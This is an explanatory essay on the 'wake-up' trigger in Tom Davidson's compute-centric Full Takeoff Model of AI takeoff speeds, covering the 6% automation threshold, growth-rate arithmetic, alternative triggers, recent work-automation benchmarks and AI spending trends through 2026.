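# The wake-up parameter in compute-centric models of AI takeoff

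## What the wake-up parameter does in a takeoff model

AI takeoff is the period between AI that matters greatly to the economy and AI that could do all the mental work in it. Forecasters disagree about how long it will last. One family of models estimates its length through a single input, the computing power that developers use to train AI systems. The best known of these is the Full Takeoff Model (FTM), which Tom Davidson, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, set out in 2023. The research group Epoch AI coded the model and ran the simulations. *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, also from Epoch AI, introduced a website where anyone can change the inputs.

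One of those inputs sets when spending on AI switches to faster growth rates. The switch happens once AI can automate a chosen share of mental work, called the trigger level. Davidson's best guess for this level is 6%. Davidson calls the switch "wake-up", and it represents investors and governments recognising AI's economic and strategic value.

The model's forecasts start from the world of about 2022, when the largest published training run had used roughly 3 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and the market for AI chips was worth perhaps $20 billion a year.

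### Computing power as the measure of progress

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, makes the strong assumption that some amount of computing would have been enough to train AI, using 2020 algorithms, to perform every cognitive task, provided that experts had two to five years to experiment with that much computing and design the training run. The amount is unknown but very large. In the model, the only effect of better algorithms is to lower the amount of computing needed. The assumption excludes a future in which such AI requires an entirely new kind of algorithm, and it leaves out training data as a separate input.

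The unit of computing is the FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation by a computer. Algorithms improve, so a FLOP can achieve more in later years. Davidson therefore uses effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms relative to those of 2020. If 2025 algorithms are ten times as efficient as 2020 algorithms, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 counts as 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute.

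Capability needs a scale too, and here the model uses the share of cognitive tasks that AI can do. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the human brain does. A plumber's work therefore contains many of them, such as looking at a leak and choosing how to fix it. Davidson weights each task by its economic value in 2020, which he takes to be the money people earned while doing it:

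weight of a task = total pay earned while doing that task ÷ total pay earned on all tasks

An hour of proofreading by someone paid $50 an hour adds $50 to the numerator of proofreading's share of all pay for cognitive tasks. "AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks" means that AI can do tasks that account for 20% of that pay, however many separate activities they include.

AI can "readily perform" a task if the necessary engineering and changes to working practices would be profitable and organisations could make them within a year if they treated them as a priority. AI can "readily automate" the task if there is also enough computing power to run enough copies of the AI to replace the people doing it. For example, Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* explains that if people write a billion emails a day, AI can automate email writing only when it can produce more than a billion equally good emails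 a day. Neither definition requires anyone to have actually handed the work over to AI.

The model's two main results are defined on this scale. The arrival date is the first year in which AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks. The takeoff duration is the number of years from when AI could readily automate 20% of them to the arrival date. Davidson concedes that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. A few isolated successes, such as automated driving, might be enough to reach 5%, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy.

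The effective FLOP gap is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do 20% of them. Davidson's best guess is 10,000 times, or four orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten). He considers anything from about one to eight OOMs plausible because his evidence supports different estimates. The language model GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute to train as its predecessor, GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would make it about five OOMs. The relation between brain size and IQ in humans suggests about two OOMs.

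Takeoff duration is roughly the gap in effective compute divided by the rate at which effective compute grows, and wake-up changes that rate.

### Why growth rates add

Davidson splits the speed into three parts, using an identity:

effective compute in the largest training run = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the run

Software efficiency is what each physical FLOP is worth in 2020 terms, and FLOP per dollar measures the quality of the hardware. Since the three quantities multiply, their logarithms add, and so do their growth rates. Writing g for a growth rate:

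g(effective compute) = g(software efficiency) + g(FLOP per dollar) + g(dollars spent on the run)

The addition is exact only for instantaneous growth rates, which Davidson uses throughout. A quantity with an instantaneous rate g grows by a factor of e^(gt) in t years. Its ordinary yearly growth is e^g − 1, and its growth in OOMs per year is g divided by 2.303, the natural logarithm of 10. An instantaneous rate of 22% is therefore ordinary growth of about 25% a year, or just under 0.1 OOMs per year. Instantaneous and ordinary rates are nearly equal when small, but at an instantaneous rate of 110% the quantity triples every year, whereas with ordinary growth of 110% it would slightly more than double.

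In the full report's example, spending on the training run grows at 30%, FLOP per dollar at 40% and software efficiency at 40%, so effective compute grows at 110%, or 0.48 OOMs a year. Crossing a gap of six OOMs then takes 12.6 years.

The same conversion shows a mistake in Davidson's figures. The training share is the fraction of the world's computing power used in the largest single training run. In one sentence of his summary, Davidson gives its growth after wake-up as about threefold a year and also as a rate of 72%. But e^0.72 is about 2.05, so a rate of 72% means roughly doubling. Tripling would need 110%, which appears in one passage of the full report, while the totals in that report use 75%. At 75% the share takes about three years to grow tenfold, and at 110% about two. The figures below use 75%.

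### One step of the simulation

The FTM moves forward in time steps, and each step starts with the largest training run. The model multiplies the three terms of the identity to get the run's effective compute, then converts that into the share of cognitive tasks AI can perform. On the best-guess settings, AI can perform 20% of tasks at 10³² FLOP of effective compute and all of them at 10³⁶, with the thresholds for the remaining tasks in between. The model also checks whether there is enough computing power to run the copies needed. There usually is, so the size of the training run nearly always determines how quickly AI automates tasks.

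Wake-up occurs when the share of tasks that AI could readily automate reaches 6%, and the faster rates then apply. Investors in the model therefore respond to what AI could do, without waiting for it to earn revenue or for firms to install it.

The next stage is production, for which *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a mathematical companion to the report, sets out separate functions for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines capital, labour and effective compute, given the current level of automation. All three use what economists call constant elasticity of substitution, in which one number controls how far plenty of work on some tasks can make up for a shortage on others. In Davidson's simplified example of an economy without capital, automating 20% of tasks raises output by a factor of at least 1.25, because the displaced workers move to the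 other 80%. With unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks, the factor approaches two.

Software research is the easiest place to see automation and spending working together. In a simplified version that leaves out some bottlenecks, the full report gives the research input as:

research input = L^(1−f) × C^f

The growth rate of the input is (1 − f) × g(L) + f × g(C), where L is the number of human researchers, C is the effective compute that runs AI researchers, and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI has automated. Wake-up raises g(L), the growth of human labour in software research, from about 20% to about 25%. It also raises g(C) by starting a rapid increase in the share of the world's computing power that runs AI researchers, up to a cap that Davidson puts at about 20% in his summary and about 10% in the full report.

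Suppose that AI has automated 6% of research tasks and that C grows at 100%. The research input grows at about 25% with the old rate for human labour and about 30% with the new one, and only six percentage points of either figure come from AI. On these numbers AI's contribution does not match that of rising human investment until it has automated roughly a quarter of the tasks. Around the trigger level, then, the rates that the modeller chooses for human spending do most of the work. (The FTM does make research somewhat easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so f can be ahead of the economy-wide share.)

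Hardware research follows the same pattern, except that a fixed fraction of the work, about 30% in Davidson's best guess, is done by physical equipment that AI cannot replace. For hardware research, wake-up raises the growth of human labour and equipment from about 4% to about 17%.

The FTM then converts research into better chips and algorithms using a semi-endogenous growth model, a standard tool in economics that relates progress to cumulative research and allows ideas to become harder to find. Each doubling of cumulative hardware research yields about five doublings of FLOP per dollar, and each doubling of cumulative software research yields about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. If software research grows by 25%, efficiency therefore grows by about 31%. Hardware could improve much more, but the effect builds slowly because a faster rate of annual spending takes years to show in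 the cumulative total.

That leaves the dollars spent on the training run, which Davidson divides in two:

dollars spent on the run = global spending on chips × training share

Wake-up changes how fast both global spending on chips and the training share, the fraction of the world's chips used for the largest training run, grow. After wake-up, global spending on chips rises by about 22% a year. Davidson in effect treats this as growth in the number of chips, because he expects demand at that stage to exceed supply, so that the limit is how fast manufacturers can expand production. The training share can grow much faster, because a developer can enlarge a run by using more of the chips that already exist. If wake-up has not happened by around 2030, the model has the training share level off, so the largest run grows only as fast as the world's computing power. After wake-up, the share grows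 by about 75% a year until it reaches a ceiling. Economic growth also adds to spending. If automation raises the annual growth of gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 3% to 7%, spending on the largest run grows four percentage points faster.

With new values for software, hardware and spending, the model computes the next training run, which is larger, automates more tasks and so speeds up the research behind the run after that. Davidson's best-guess settings for the five rates that wake-up changes are these:

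| What grows | Rate before wake-up | Rate after wake-up |
|---|---|---|
| Labour and equipment in hardware research | about 4% | about 17% |
| Labour in software research | about 20% | about 25% |
| Global spending on chips | slower | about 22% |
| Training share | zero from about 2030 | about 75%, up to a ceiling |
| Share of computing power that runs AI researchers | slower | rapid, up to a ceiling |

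Just after wake-up, spending on the largest run grows at 97% a year, software efficiency at 31%, and FLOP per dollar at a little over 20%, close to its earlier pace. By the identity, these rates add up to about 150%, or roughly two-thirds of an OOM a year, excluding any help from AI in research. Half of that growth comes from the training share alone. That half disappears when the share reaches its ceiling, and Davidson puts growth from then on at about 0.4 OOMs a year.

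The 6% trigger also comes well before the 20% mark from which takeoff duration is measured. In the best-guess scenario, the faster rates already apply when takeoff starts, and some of the burst may be over.

### A fixed path for spending: Bio Anchors

Davidson built the FTM on the model in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors report, also written at Open Philanthropy, which has no trigger. Bio Anchors estimates when developers will be able to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would speed up economic growth about tenfold. It compares AI with biological systems to estimate how much computing the training would take, then projects how fast algorithms will lower that requirement and how fast training runs will grow to meet it.

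In Cotra's best guess, as Davidson's full report restates it, spending on the largest run doubles every two and a half years, an instantaneous rate of 28% a year, until it reaches 1% of US GDP, and then grows at 3%. FLOP per dollar and software efficiency also each grow at about 28% until they near their limits. Effective compute therefore grows at about 84% a year at first, or 0.36 OOMs, and at about 59%, or 0.26 OOMs, once spending growth slows. A gap of four OOMs would take 11 years to cross at the faster rate and 15 at the slower one.

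In Bio Anchors, spending growth slows as the budget gets large, and nothing AI can do along the way affects the path of spending. An AI system able to do a tenth of all office work would not change the next year's projected spending. It would not speed up research either, because Bio Anchors projects progress in hardware and algorithms as steady trends. In a forum post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson describes the two major changes he made. Progress now depends on research spending, and AI that falls short of full automation now contributes to research and to the economy. Wake-up connects these changes by making spending depend on how much AI can automate.

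### Why Davidson made spending respond

Davidson's reason is how much AI could add to world output. That output was about $100 trillion a year, and about half of it paid for human labour. AI that automated 20% of that labour could add about $10 trillion a year, and AI at the 6% trigger level could add about $3 trillion. He thought that AI short of full automation could eventually be worth tens of trillions of dollars a year, and probably hundreds.

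Investment was far smaller. Besides the $20 billion market for AI chips, Davidson guesses in the full report that a few billion dollars a year went to research on such chips and between $10 billion and $100 billion to the people who write the software of leading AI systems. Even the whole semiconductor industry, most of which had little to do with AI, took in about $550 billion and spent about $70 billion on research. Davidson claims that companies and governments already knew AI was important, but were spending as though it were worth much less than he believed. Once the governments of powerful countries, the heads of large technology companies and the armed forces shared his view, he expected them to raise investment as fast as they could until it reached trillions of dollars a year.

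A constant growth rate cannot represent a change of mind on that scale. If Davidson is right about what AI is worth, spending in a model that extends the trend of the early 2020s will grow too slowly at some point, probably the point that matters most for takeoff. The argument is much weaker on timing. He thinks people would recognize AI's value at the very latest when it was producing tens of trillions of dollars a year, and probably much earlier, when impressive demonstrations made its potential obvious. That range is wide, and the modeler has to choose one point in it as the trigger level.

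The size of the response is also uncertain, and Davidson describes his growth rates as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". The extra money might come from AI companies reinvesting their earnings or from outsiders persuaded by a demonstration. Davidson estimates only how fast total investment would grow, without modeling either source in detail.

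## Choosing the level of automation that triggers recognition

The 6% trigger counts the work that AI could readily automate, whether or not any employer has automated it. Suppose a new system could take over bookkeeping, and firms that made it a priority could profitably switch within a year. All earnings from bookkeeping would then count towards the 6% immediately, even if every bookkeeper still had a job.

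There must also be enough chips to run the copies, but their cost is unlikely to prevent this. Davidson takes 10¹⁵ operations a second as a standard estimate for the human brain, and when he wrote, renting that much computing cost about $10 an hour. He expected the price to keep falling, so that AI able to do a task would soon do it more cheaply than a person.

### What 6% of cognitive tasks is worth

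At the trigger level, AI could add about $3 trillion a year to world output. This figure is based on world wages of about $50 trillion a year, so each 1% of tasks, weighted by pay, is worth about $0.5 trillion a year.

This conversion is rough, and Davidson points out errors in both directions. It is too high because many jobs include physical work that software cannot do, and too low because AI would probably produce more than the people it replaced. In his simplified economy without capital, automating a fraction x of tasks multiplies output by between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³. The lower factor applies if people concentrate on the remaining tasks and AI only keeps up with their new, higher output per task. The upper factor applies if there is no limit to how much AI labour goes into the automated tasks. For x = 0.06 the factors are 1.06 and 1.20, which would add $6 trillion to $20 trillion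 to world output of $100 trillion. Halving both amounts to allow for work that AI cannot do leaves $3 trillion to $10 trillion, so the usual figure for the trigger is at the bottom of the range.

These sums are not forecasts of what AI companies would earn, because competition can push the price of an automated task far below the wage once paid for it. The task's share of all spending then falls, as happened with growing food. Davidson fixes the weights at 2020 values because automating a task would otherwise shrink its weight, and the measure could miss some of the progress in AI.

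### Why 6% and not some other level

Davidson calls 6% his current best guess but gives no argument for it, even in his longer discussion of wake-up in the *Takeoff speeds report*. His other estimates narrow the choice. When he wrote, valuations put the AI market at $10 billion to $100 billion a year, which suggested to him that AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks. A trigger below that level would have made the model apply the faster growth rates from the start. At the upper end, he thinks wake-up will very likely have happened by 20% automation, because automating that much would, on a simple calculation, raise world output by a quarter.

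Any value between about 1% and 20% is consistent with these two judgements. The geometric mean of those bounds is about 4.5%, so 6% is a reasonable choice but not a precise one.

It also lies very close to 5%, which Davidson rejected as the starting point of takeoff because a few isolated successes, such as automated driving, might be enough to reach it. The same few successes would bring the model almost to wake-up. That may be right, since investors would find it hard to ignore self-driving vehicles everywhere, but they might respond by paying for more self-driving vehicles, whereas wake-up in the FTM also speeds up chip production, research and the largest training runs. A trigger based only on the total share of tasks does not distinguish a few narrow successes from modest progress across all office work, even though the latter is much better evidence that general-purpose AI is worth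 funding.

### Turning the trigger into effective compute

To find when AI reaches 6%, the model uses a curve that links effective compute to the share of tasks AI can perform. The best-guess settings put 20% at 10³² FLOP and 100% at 10³⁶ FLOP. The *Takeoff speeds report* sets the distance from about 1% to 20% at half the distance from 20% to 100%, which is two OOMs here and puts 1% at about 10³⁰ FLOP. Davidson calls the method for filling in the remaining points "pretty hacky", but it ensures that each additional OOM unlocks more tasks than the one before.

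Because the pace of automation rises with compute, AI must reach 6% between about 3 × 10³⁰ and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. If AI gained tasks at an even pace between 10³⁰ and 10³², it would gain 9.5 percentage points per OOM and reach 6% at the lower figure. Since the pace rises, AI gets there later. The average pace between 20% and 100% is 20 points per OOM, so the pace before 20% can be no faster. Counting back from 20% at that maximum pace gives the higher figure.

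| Share of cognitive tasks | Value at 2020 wages | Effective compute, best guess |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.5 trillion a year | about 10³⁰ FLOP |
| 6% (trigger level) | $3 trillion a year | 3 × 10³⁰ to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP |
| 20% (start of takeoff) | $10 trillion a year | 10³² FLOP |
| 100% (arrival date) | $50 trillion a year | 10³⁶ FLOP |

The trigger therefore requires roughly one million to seven million times the compute of the largest published training run of 2022, with better algorithms supplying part of the increase. Reaching 20% automation requires another 0.7 to 1.5 OOMs. Just after wake-up, the model sets growth at about two-thirds of an OOM a year. At that rate, the increase takes between one and a little over two years, so the faster growth rates have already applied for that long when takeoff officially begins.

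The rule that halves the lower gap is a compromise, and it probably makes wake-up too late. Davidson says his best guess is that the distance from 1% to 20% is at least about as large as the distance from 20% to 100%. He did not use this guess in the model because it would rule out some scenarios he wanted to run. For example, if full automation needed only 10³⁰ FLOP and the main gap were four OOMs, 20% would fall at 10²⁶ FLOP and 1% at 10²². Developers had already trained systems with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by 2022, so AI should by then have been able to do well over 1% of tasks and add far more than $500 billion a year to output, but nothing in AI revenues suggested that it could.

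This conflict does not arise, however, when full automation takes 10³⁶ FLOP. Equal gaps would put 1% automation at 10²⁸ FLOP, and AI could then reach 6% with as little as 10²⁹. So in the central scenario, a rule that Davidson adopted to keep other scenarios available may delay wake-up by more than an order of magnitude of effective compute.

The sampling of inputs also makes the curve depend on a judgement about existing systems. For the runs that gave the model's range of forecasts, Davidson and Epoch AI drew most inputs at random, and drew again whenever the combination implied that AI could already readily automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development. Rejecting these combinations lowered the median gap between 20% and 100% automation from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3. The estimate of how much work AI can do today therefore affects the whole forecast, including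 when wake-up occurs.

### Other events that could count as recognition

Using the share of automatable tasks as the wake-up threshold is convenient because the simulation calculates it at every step. But nobody can look up this share in the real world, and it may not be what changes investors' minds. Each alternative is closer to how people come to recognise AI's value, but harder to connect to effective compute.

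AI revenue is the easiest to observe, since listed companies publish accounts, and it is directly linked to spending because companies can reinvest what they earn. It would also be the slowest, because revenue comes only after customers have adopted a product, and it excludes the value they keep when prices are low. Davidson cites, without vouching for them, market estimates in which the value added by AI doubled about every two years. At that pace, revenue would take about ten years to grow from $100 billion to $3 trillion, and more than 16 years from $10 billion. A revenue trigger would need a much lower threshold to mark the beginning of recognition, and the modeller would then have to explain why people would be persuaded at, say, $200 billion but not at $100 billion.

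Davidson thought impressive demonstrations were likely to bring about wake-up, and these would come much sooner, because a demonstration needs only one trained system and an audience. It does not need enough chips to replace a workforce, or any change to how firms work, so a capability can impress investors a year or more before it counts as readily automatable. His simplest estimate of takeoff also separates demonstration from deployment, giving about eight years to cross the gap if developers only ever demonstrated their systems and nobody deployed them.

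Choosing a demonstration as the trigger is hard because there is no scale of impressiveness. Demonstrations have public dates, but it is easy to pick the decisive one afterwards, once spending has risen. Some are also impressive for poor reasons, for example because the task looks like paid work but leaves out the checking and context that make the real job hard. The practical way to represent recognition through demonstrations in the FTM is to lower the trigger level, perhaps to 1% or 2%. The reduction stands for the gap between seeing a capability and being able to use it, whose size the modeller has to guess.

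Investors' expectations could change earlier still. The return on a chip factory depends on sales years later, so a rational investor would act on a credible forecast without waiting for the capability to arrive. Share prices, company valuations and spending plans give some indication of what investors expect, and AI investment had reached hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2025. But a technology company's share price may also rise because of lower interest rates or profits from an unrelated business. Expectations can also fall again, whereas wake-up in the FTM cannot be reversed.

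A fixed threshold also cannot represent the effect of investors' expectations. If investors foresee that AI will reach 6% in a certain year, they spend more beforehand, and AI reaches 6% sooner. *GATE* (2025), a later model that combines AI development with the wider economy, instead lets investment respond to conditions within the model, so it doesn't need a separate moment of recognition.

Perceived military value might matter most to governments, which can spend without expecting a profit and may react at a different time from investors. Wage weights are a poor guide to this value. The people who look for weaknesses in enemy computer networks earn a tiny part of the world's pay, so AI that did all their work would barely raise the wage-weighted share of tasks automated. It might still alter the balance between attack and defence, and convince a defence ministry of AI's importance long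 before that share reached 6%. Outsiders would find it hardest to tell when this kind of recognition happened, because much of the evidence is secret. Published military budgets and export controls reveal it only in part, and after a delay.

The most literal trigger would be a count of who has recognised AI's importance. As an alternative way to measure takeoff, the *Takeoff speeds report* suggests starting from AI that makes more than 30% of world leaders realise it will be transformative. A researcher could try to estimate that share from speeches and interviews. But Davidson says his framework gives no straightforward prediction for such a milestone, because someone would first have to translate it into a share of tasks, a rate of economic growth or another quantity that the model calculates. For a simulation, 6% of tasks is still the most usable trigger, if the modeller treats it as a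 stand-in for demonstrations and expectations and tries a wide range of values.

### Problems with measuring the share of tasks

To apply the trigger to the real world, someone has to estimate how much work AI can do. Davidson says that, in principle, a researcher could list what each worker does, how long it takes and what it pays, and then ask whether AI could do it after limited engineering and reorganisation. He admits that this would involve many arbitrary decisions, but thinks it could support rough conclusions. He suggests that a sceptic can treat the percentage as an arbitrary scale that runs from the AI of the early 2020s to AI that can do everything. That defence works for the curve as a whole but less well for the trigger, because if the scale is arbitrary, 6% no longer corresponds to $3 trillion, and that sum was the reason to expect investors to respond.

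How finely the researcher divides the work also matters. Davidson intends tasks to be the smallest components of a job, so that AI either can or cannot do each one, but employers often cannot use such small pieces separately. He illustrates this with an imaginary economy of 100 small tasks, in which every job needs 90 of them and partial automation becomes practical only when AI can do 80 of the 90. AI that could do six of the 100 would appear to have reached the trigger level, but no firm could profitably use it, so under the definition of "readily" the correct figure would be zero. The share would stay near zero for a long time and then rise steeply, passing 6%, 20% and much higher levels in quick succession, so the 6% level would give investors little warning.

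Each further improvement in an AI system's accuracy tends to cost more than the last, so for many tasks partial automation is cheapest, with AI producing a draft and a person correcting it. A study that counts these tasks as automated will report a much higher share of automated tasks than one that counts only tasks AI does alone.

The list of tasks also changes. Technology has automated much of what people did for a living centuries ago without causing explosive growth, because the change was slow and people moved to other work. People will find new tasks again, and AI that can do everything on the 2020 list might be unable to do some of them. Davidson's partial answer is to treat each new task as a new use of an old one, so that the work AI cannot do becomes more important. He concedes that the objection still makes the percentage less meaningful to him. The problem is smaller for the trigger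 than for the arrival date, since only a few years' worth of new tasks would have appeared by the time AI reached 6%, unless progress was very slow.

Automation can also make further automation easier. Once a firm has standardised its invoices so that software can read them, less capable AI can handle the payments. The compute needed to automate a given share of tasks should therefore fall after related tasks have been automated, but the FTM keeps it fixed. Davidson thinks the effect is small compared with his uncertainty about the curve.

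The most common mistake is probably to confuse capability with adoption. Surveys of how many firms use AI, or how often workers use it, measure adoption. Adoption can be far below the trigger level after capability has passed it, because firms are slow to reorganise. It can also be far above the trigger level before capability reaches it. If half of all office workers used AI to tidy up their emails, usage would be 50%, but the share of pay that AI could take over might be under 1%.

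### What tests of paid work show

Three studies from late 2025 tried to measure capability more directly, and they give very different readings.

The strictest measure is *Remote Labor Index* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. They collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as animation, architecture, game development and data analysis. AI agents received the same brief and files, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Taken as a share of tasks, that is less than half the trigger level. But an agent that did nine-tenths of a project well and failed on the rest scored nothing, whereas some of the parts it did well might count under Davidson's definition. The mix of projects also differs greatly from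 the mix of work in the economy.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) used shorter and better-specified work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs, covering 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. For 220 of these tasks, other professionals compared the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. They rated the work of the best system, Claude Opus 4.1, at least as good as the expert's in just under 48% of cases. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 71% for its newer GPT-5.2.

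People in these occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in the United States. If AI could take over 48% of their work, that would be worth about $1.4 trillion, or 3% of world wages, and 71% would be worth about 4%. Including the same occupations in other countries could well bring the total above 6%. Converting test results into wages is the weak step in this calculation. Each task came with complete instructions and the necessary files, and preparing these is often the part of the job that takes experience. An employer also cannot replace an accountant with AI just because it does as well in half of all comparisons. *GDPval* is therefore closer to an upper estimate of what those systems could readily automate in the occupations it covers.

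*The Iceberg Index* (2025), by Ayush Chopra and colleagues, already uses the right unit. It matched the abilities of more than 13,000 AI tools to the skills that 151 million US workers use, and weighted the overlap by wages. The overlap was 11.7% of wage value, about $1.2 trillion a year, which is nearly twice the trigger level. In the technology jobs where AI use was already visible, the figure was 2.2%. But an overlap in skills shows only that a tool exists for that kind of work, not that it is reliable enough to replace someone or that the change would pay for itself within a year. As a measure of readily automatable work, 11.7% is therefore probably also too high.

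Depending on the test, a modeller could put AI at the end of 2025 well below the trigger, close to it or past it. Developers have since released stronger systems, which can only raise the readings. Even the lowest reading is hard to reconcile with the original curve, because on Epoch AI's default settings AI does not reach 1% of tasks until about 2029.

The discrepancy matters more for the curve than for the choice of 6%. Suppose that systems trained with about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute, a rough figure for the leading models of late 2024, could readily automate just 1% of cognitive tasks. If the ratios between the thresholds stay the same, each threshold falls to a thousandth of its best-guess value. Full automation then needs 10³³ FLOP, and AI reaches the trigger level at around 10²⁸.

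## Setting spending growth before the trigger

How soon AI reaches the trigger level also depends on how fast spending grows beforehand. Davidson based the FTM's pre-trigger growth rates on data that ended around 2022, just before investment in AI chips rose sharply. By late 2026 most of those rates were far too low, and the largest training runs were growing faster than he had expected even after wake-up.

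### Where the original rates come from

For hardware research, Davidson uses the research budget of the whole semiconductor industry, about $80 billion in 2022. After inflation, this budget grew by about 10% a year in earlier decades, about 4% a year between 2000 and 2020, and about 5% most recently, so the *Takeoff speeds report* assumes 4–5% before wake-up. Because of this slowdown, the cumulative total, on which progress in chips depends, also grows more slowly each year, and FLOP per dollar improves more slowly in the model during the 2020s. Davidson noted that counting only research on AI chips could imply the opposite, because that smaller budget could grow much faster than the industry's.

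The 20% growth rate for software research comes from the economist Tamay Besiroglu's dissertation, which estimated research effort by counting the people publishing in three branches of machine learning. Between 2012 and 2020, their number grew by 20% a year in computer vision, 36% in language processing and 42% in work on graphs. Davidson chose the lowest figure because his estimate of the returns to software research also came from computer vision, where the computing needed for a fixed score on an image-recognition test halved every 16 months. That implied 2.5 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research. He halved this to 1.25, reasoning that researchers get unusually quick feedback on image recognition. Research growth of 20% a year then gives efficiency growth of 25% a year.

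Davidson based his starting estimate for the cost of the largest training run on PaLM, a language model that Google trained in 2022 for roughly $10 million. His median guess for 2030 was $4 billion, 400 times as much, which matches the Bio Anchors projection. Over eight years, this is a continuously compounded rate of 75% a year, or slightly more than a doubling every year. He expected the number of chips in the world to grow only about fivefold in that time, or 20% a year on the same basis, so the share of chips used for the largest training run had to grow 80-fold. After 2030, that share stays flat until wake-up.

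If better chips and better software each add about 25%, effective compute grows by about 125% a year (0.54 OOMs) until 2030, and by about 0.3 OOMs a year from then on. Wake-up therefore raises growth more if it happens after 2030. If AI reaches the trigger in 2035, growth more than doubles, from 0.3 OOMs a year to nearly 0.7, whereas in 2027 it would rise to that rate from 0.54.

### Spending from 2022 to 2026

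NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, sold about $10 billion of data-centre products in the whole of its fiscal year 2022, which ended that January. For the three months to 25 October 2026, NVIDIA reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion, about 93% of its total revenue of $115.8 billion. A year of sales at that pace would be worth $430 billion, or 43 times the earlier figure. The midpoints of the two periods are about 5.1 years apart:

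growth rate = ln(43) ÷ 5.1 = 74% a year

This is again slightly more than doubling every year. Data-centre revenue grew by 110% in the latest year, which is also 74% as an instantaneous rate, but growth was uneven in between. Sales jumped in 2023, then grew by about 70% a year before speeding up again. By the quarter ending in July 2026, NVIDIA's *Quarterly Results* (2026) showed data-centre revenue up 117% on the year before.

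When Davidson wrote, the trend in AI chip sales pointed to a market 15 times as large by 2030, or $300 billion a year from his base of $20 billion. NVIDIA's data-centre revenue alone was running above that rate by the middle of 2026, although it includes networking equipment as well as chips.

Investment in data centres has grown at a similar pace. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Josh You, 2026) estimates that capital spending by the largest cloud companies is growing by about 70% a year, and that total AI capital spending in 2026 is close to $1 trillion a year. That is almost 1% of GWP, and nearly twice the revenue of the semiconductor industry when Davidson made his estimates. Much of it pays for buildings and power equipment, so it is not a direct measure of spending on chips.

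Training costs have also grown faster than in the FTM. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, they are rising 3.5-fold a year, a continuously compounded rate of 125%. Starting from $10 million in 2022, costs growing at that rate would reach about $1.5 billion in 2026 and pass $4 billion in early 2027. This would complete Davidson's 400-fold increase in under five years instead of eight.

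### Separating prices from computing power

These dollar figures cannot go straight into the FTM, because it uses spending on chips to represent the number of chips. Davidson deliberately ignores any rise in the price of a chip of fixed quality. If a shortage doubled the price of every chip and buyers still bought the same number, revenue would double, but spending in the FTM's sense would stay the same.

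Some of the money has gone on higher prices rather than more computing. Epoch AI's newsletter reported that the price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Wider profit margins at NVIDIA, however, explain little of its latest revenue growth. Its gross margin of 74.8% implies that it spent about $29 billion supplying the products it sold in the October quarter, up from $15 billion a year earlier. These costs rose by 92%, compared with 103% for revenue, though more expensive components may explain part of the increase in costs.

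Over a longer period, buyers have received much more computing for each dollar. Epoch AI's estimates by chip type add up to $3.8 billion of spending on AI chips in the first quarter of 2023 and $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, a 16-fold increase in constant 2025 dollars. Performance per dollar rose about 2.5-fold over the same period, so buyers got roughly 40 times as much computing power. A new chip can cost more and still provide more computing per dollar. NVIDIA's GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but does about 200 times as much work.

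It is therefore safer to estimate spending growth from growth in computing power. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year, so real spending on chips has grown by 68% a year (2.5 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 1.68), which agrees well with the 70% growth in capital spending. As an instantaneous rate, it is 52%, more than twice the 20% that Davidson assumed before wake-up and the 22% he assumed afterwards.

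The 49% is less certain than the spending figures. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, so the trend may partly reflect where the data start and stop. Epoch AI also prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what the companies pay their manufacturers, which makes those chips look cheap beside NVIDIA's. If performance per dollar is improving more slowly than estimated, spending must be growing faster to produce the same total growth in computing power.

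### How fast effective compute is growing

The computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.7 OOMs a year. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold, and estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 170 times the largest published run of 2022. The trend is less certain after early 2025 because developers have disclosed little about their most recent models, but the separate estimates of cost and hardware support it. If costs rise 3.5-fold a year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing as the year before, training compute should grow 5.2-fold a year.

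Physical compute alone has therefore grown as fast as effective compute grows in the FTM just after wake-up. Adding Davidson's cautious figure of 25% a year for software improvement raises the total to 0.81 OOMs a year. Davidson also says in his summary that software efficiency was already doubling roughly once a year, which would bring the total to 1.0. Even if training compute grew only fourfold a year, the bottom of the confidence interval, the total would be 0.71 with the cautious software figure.

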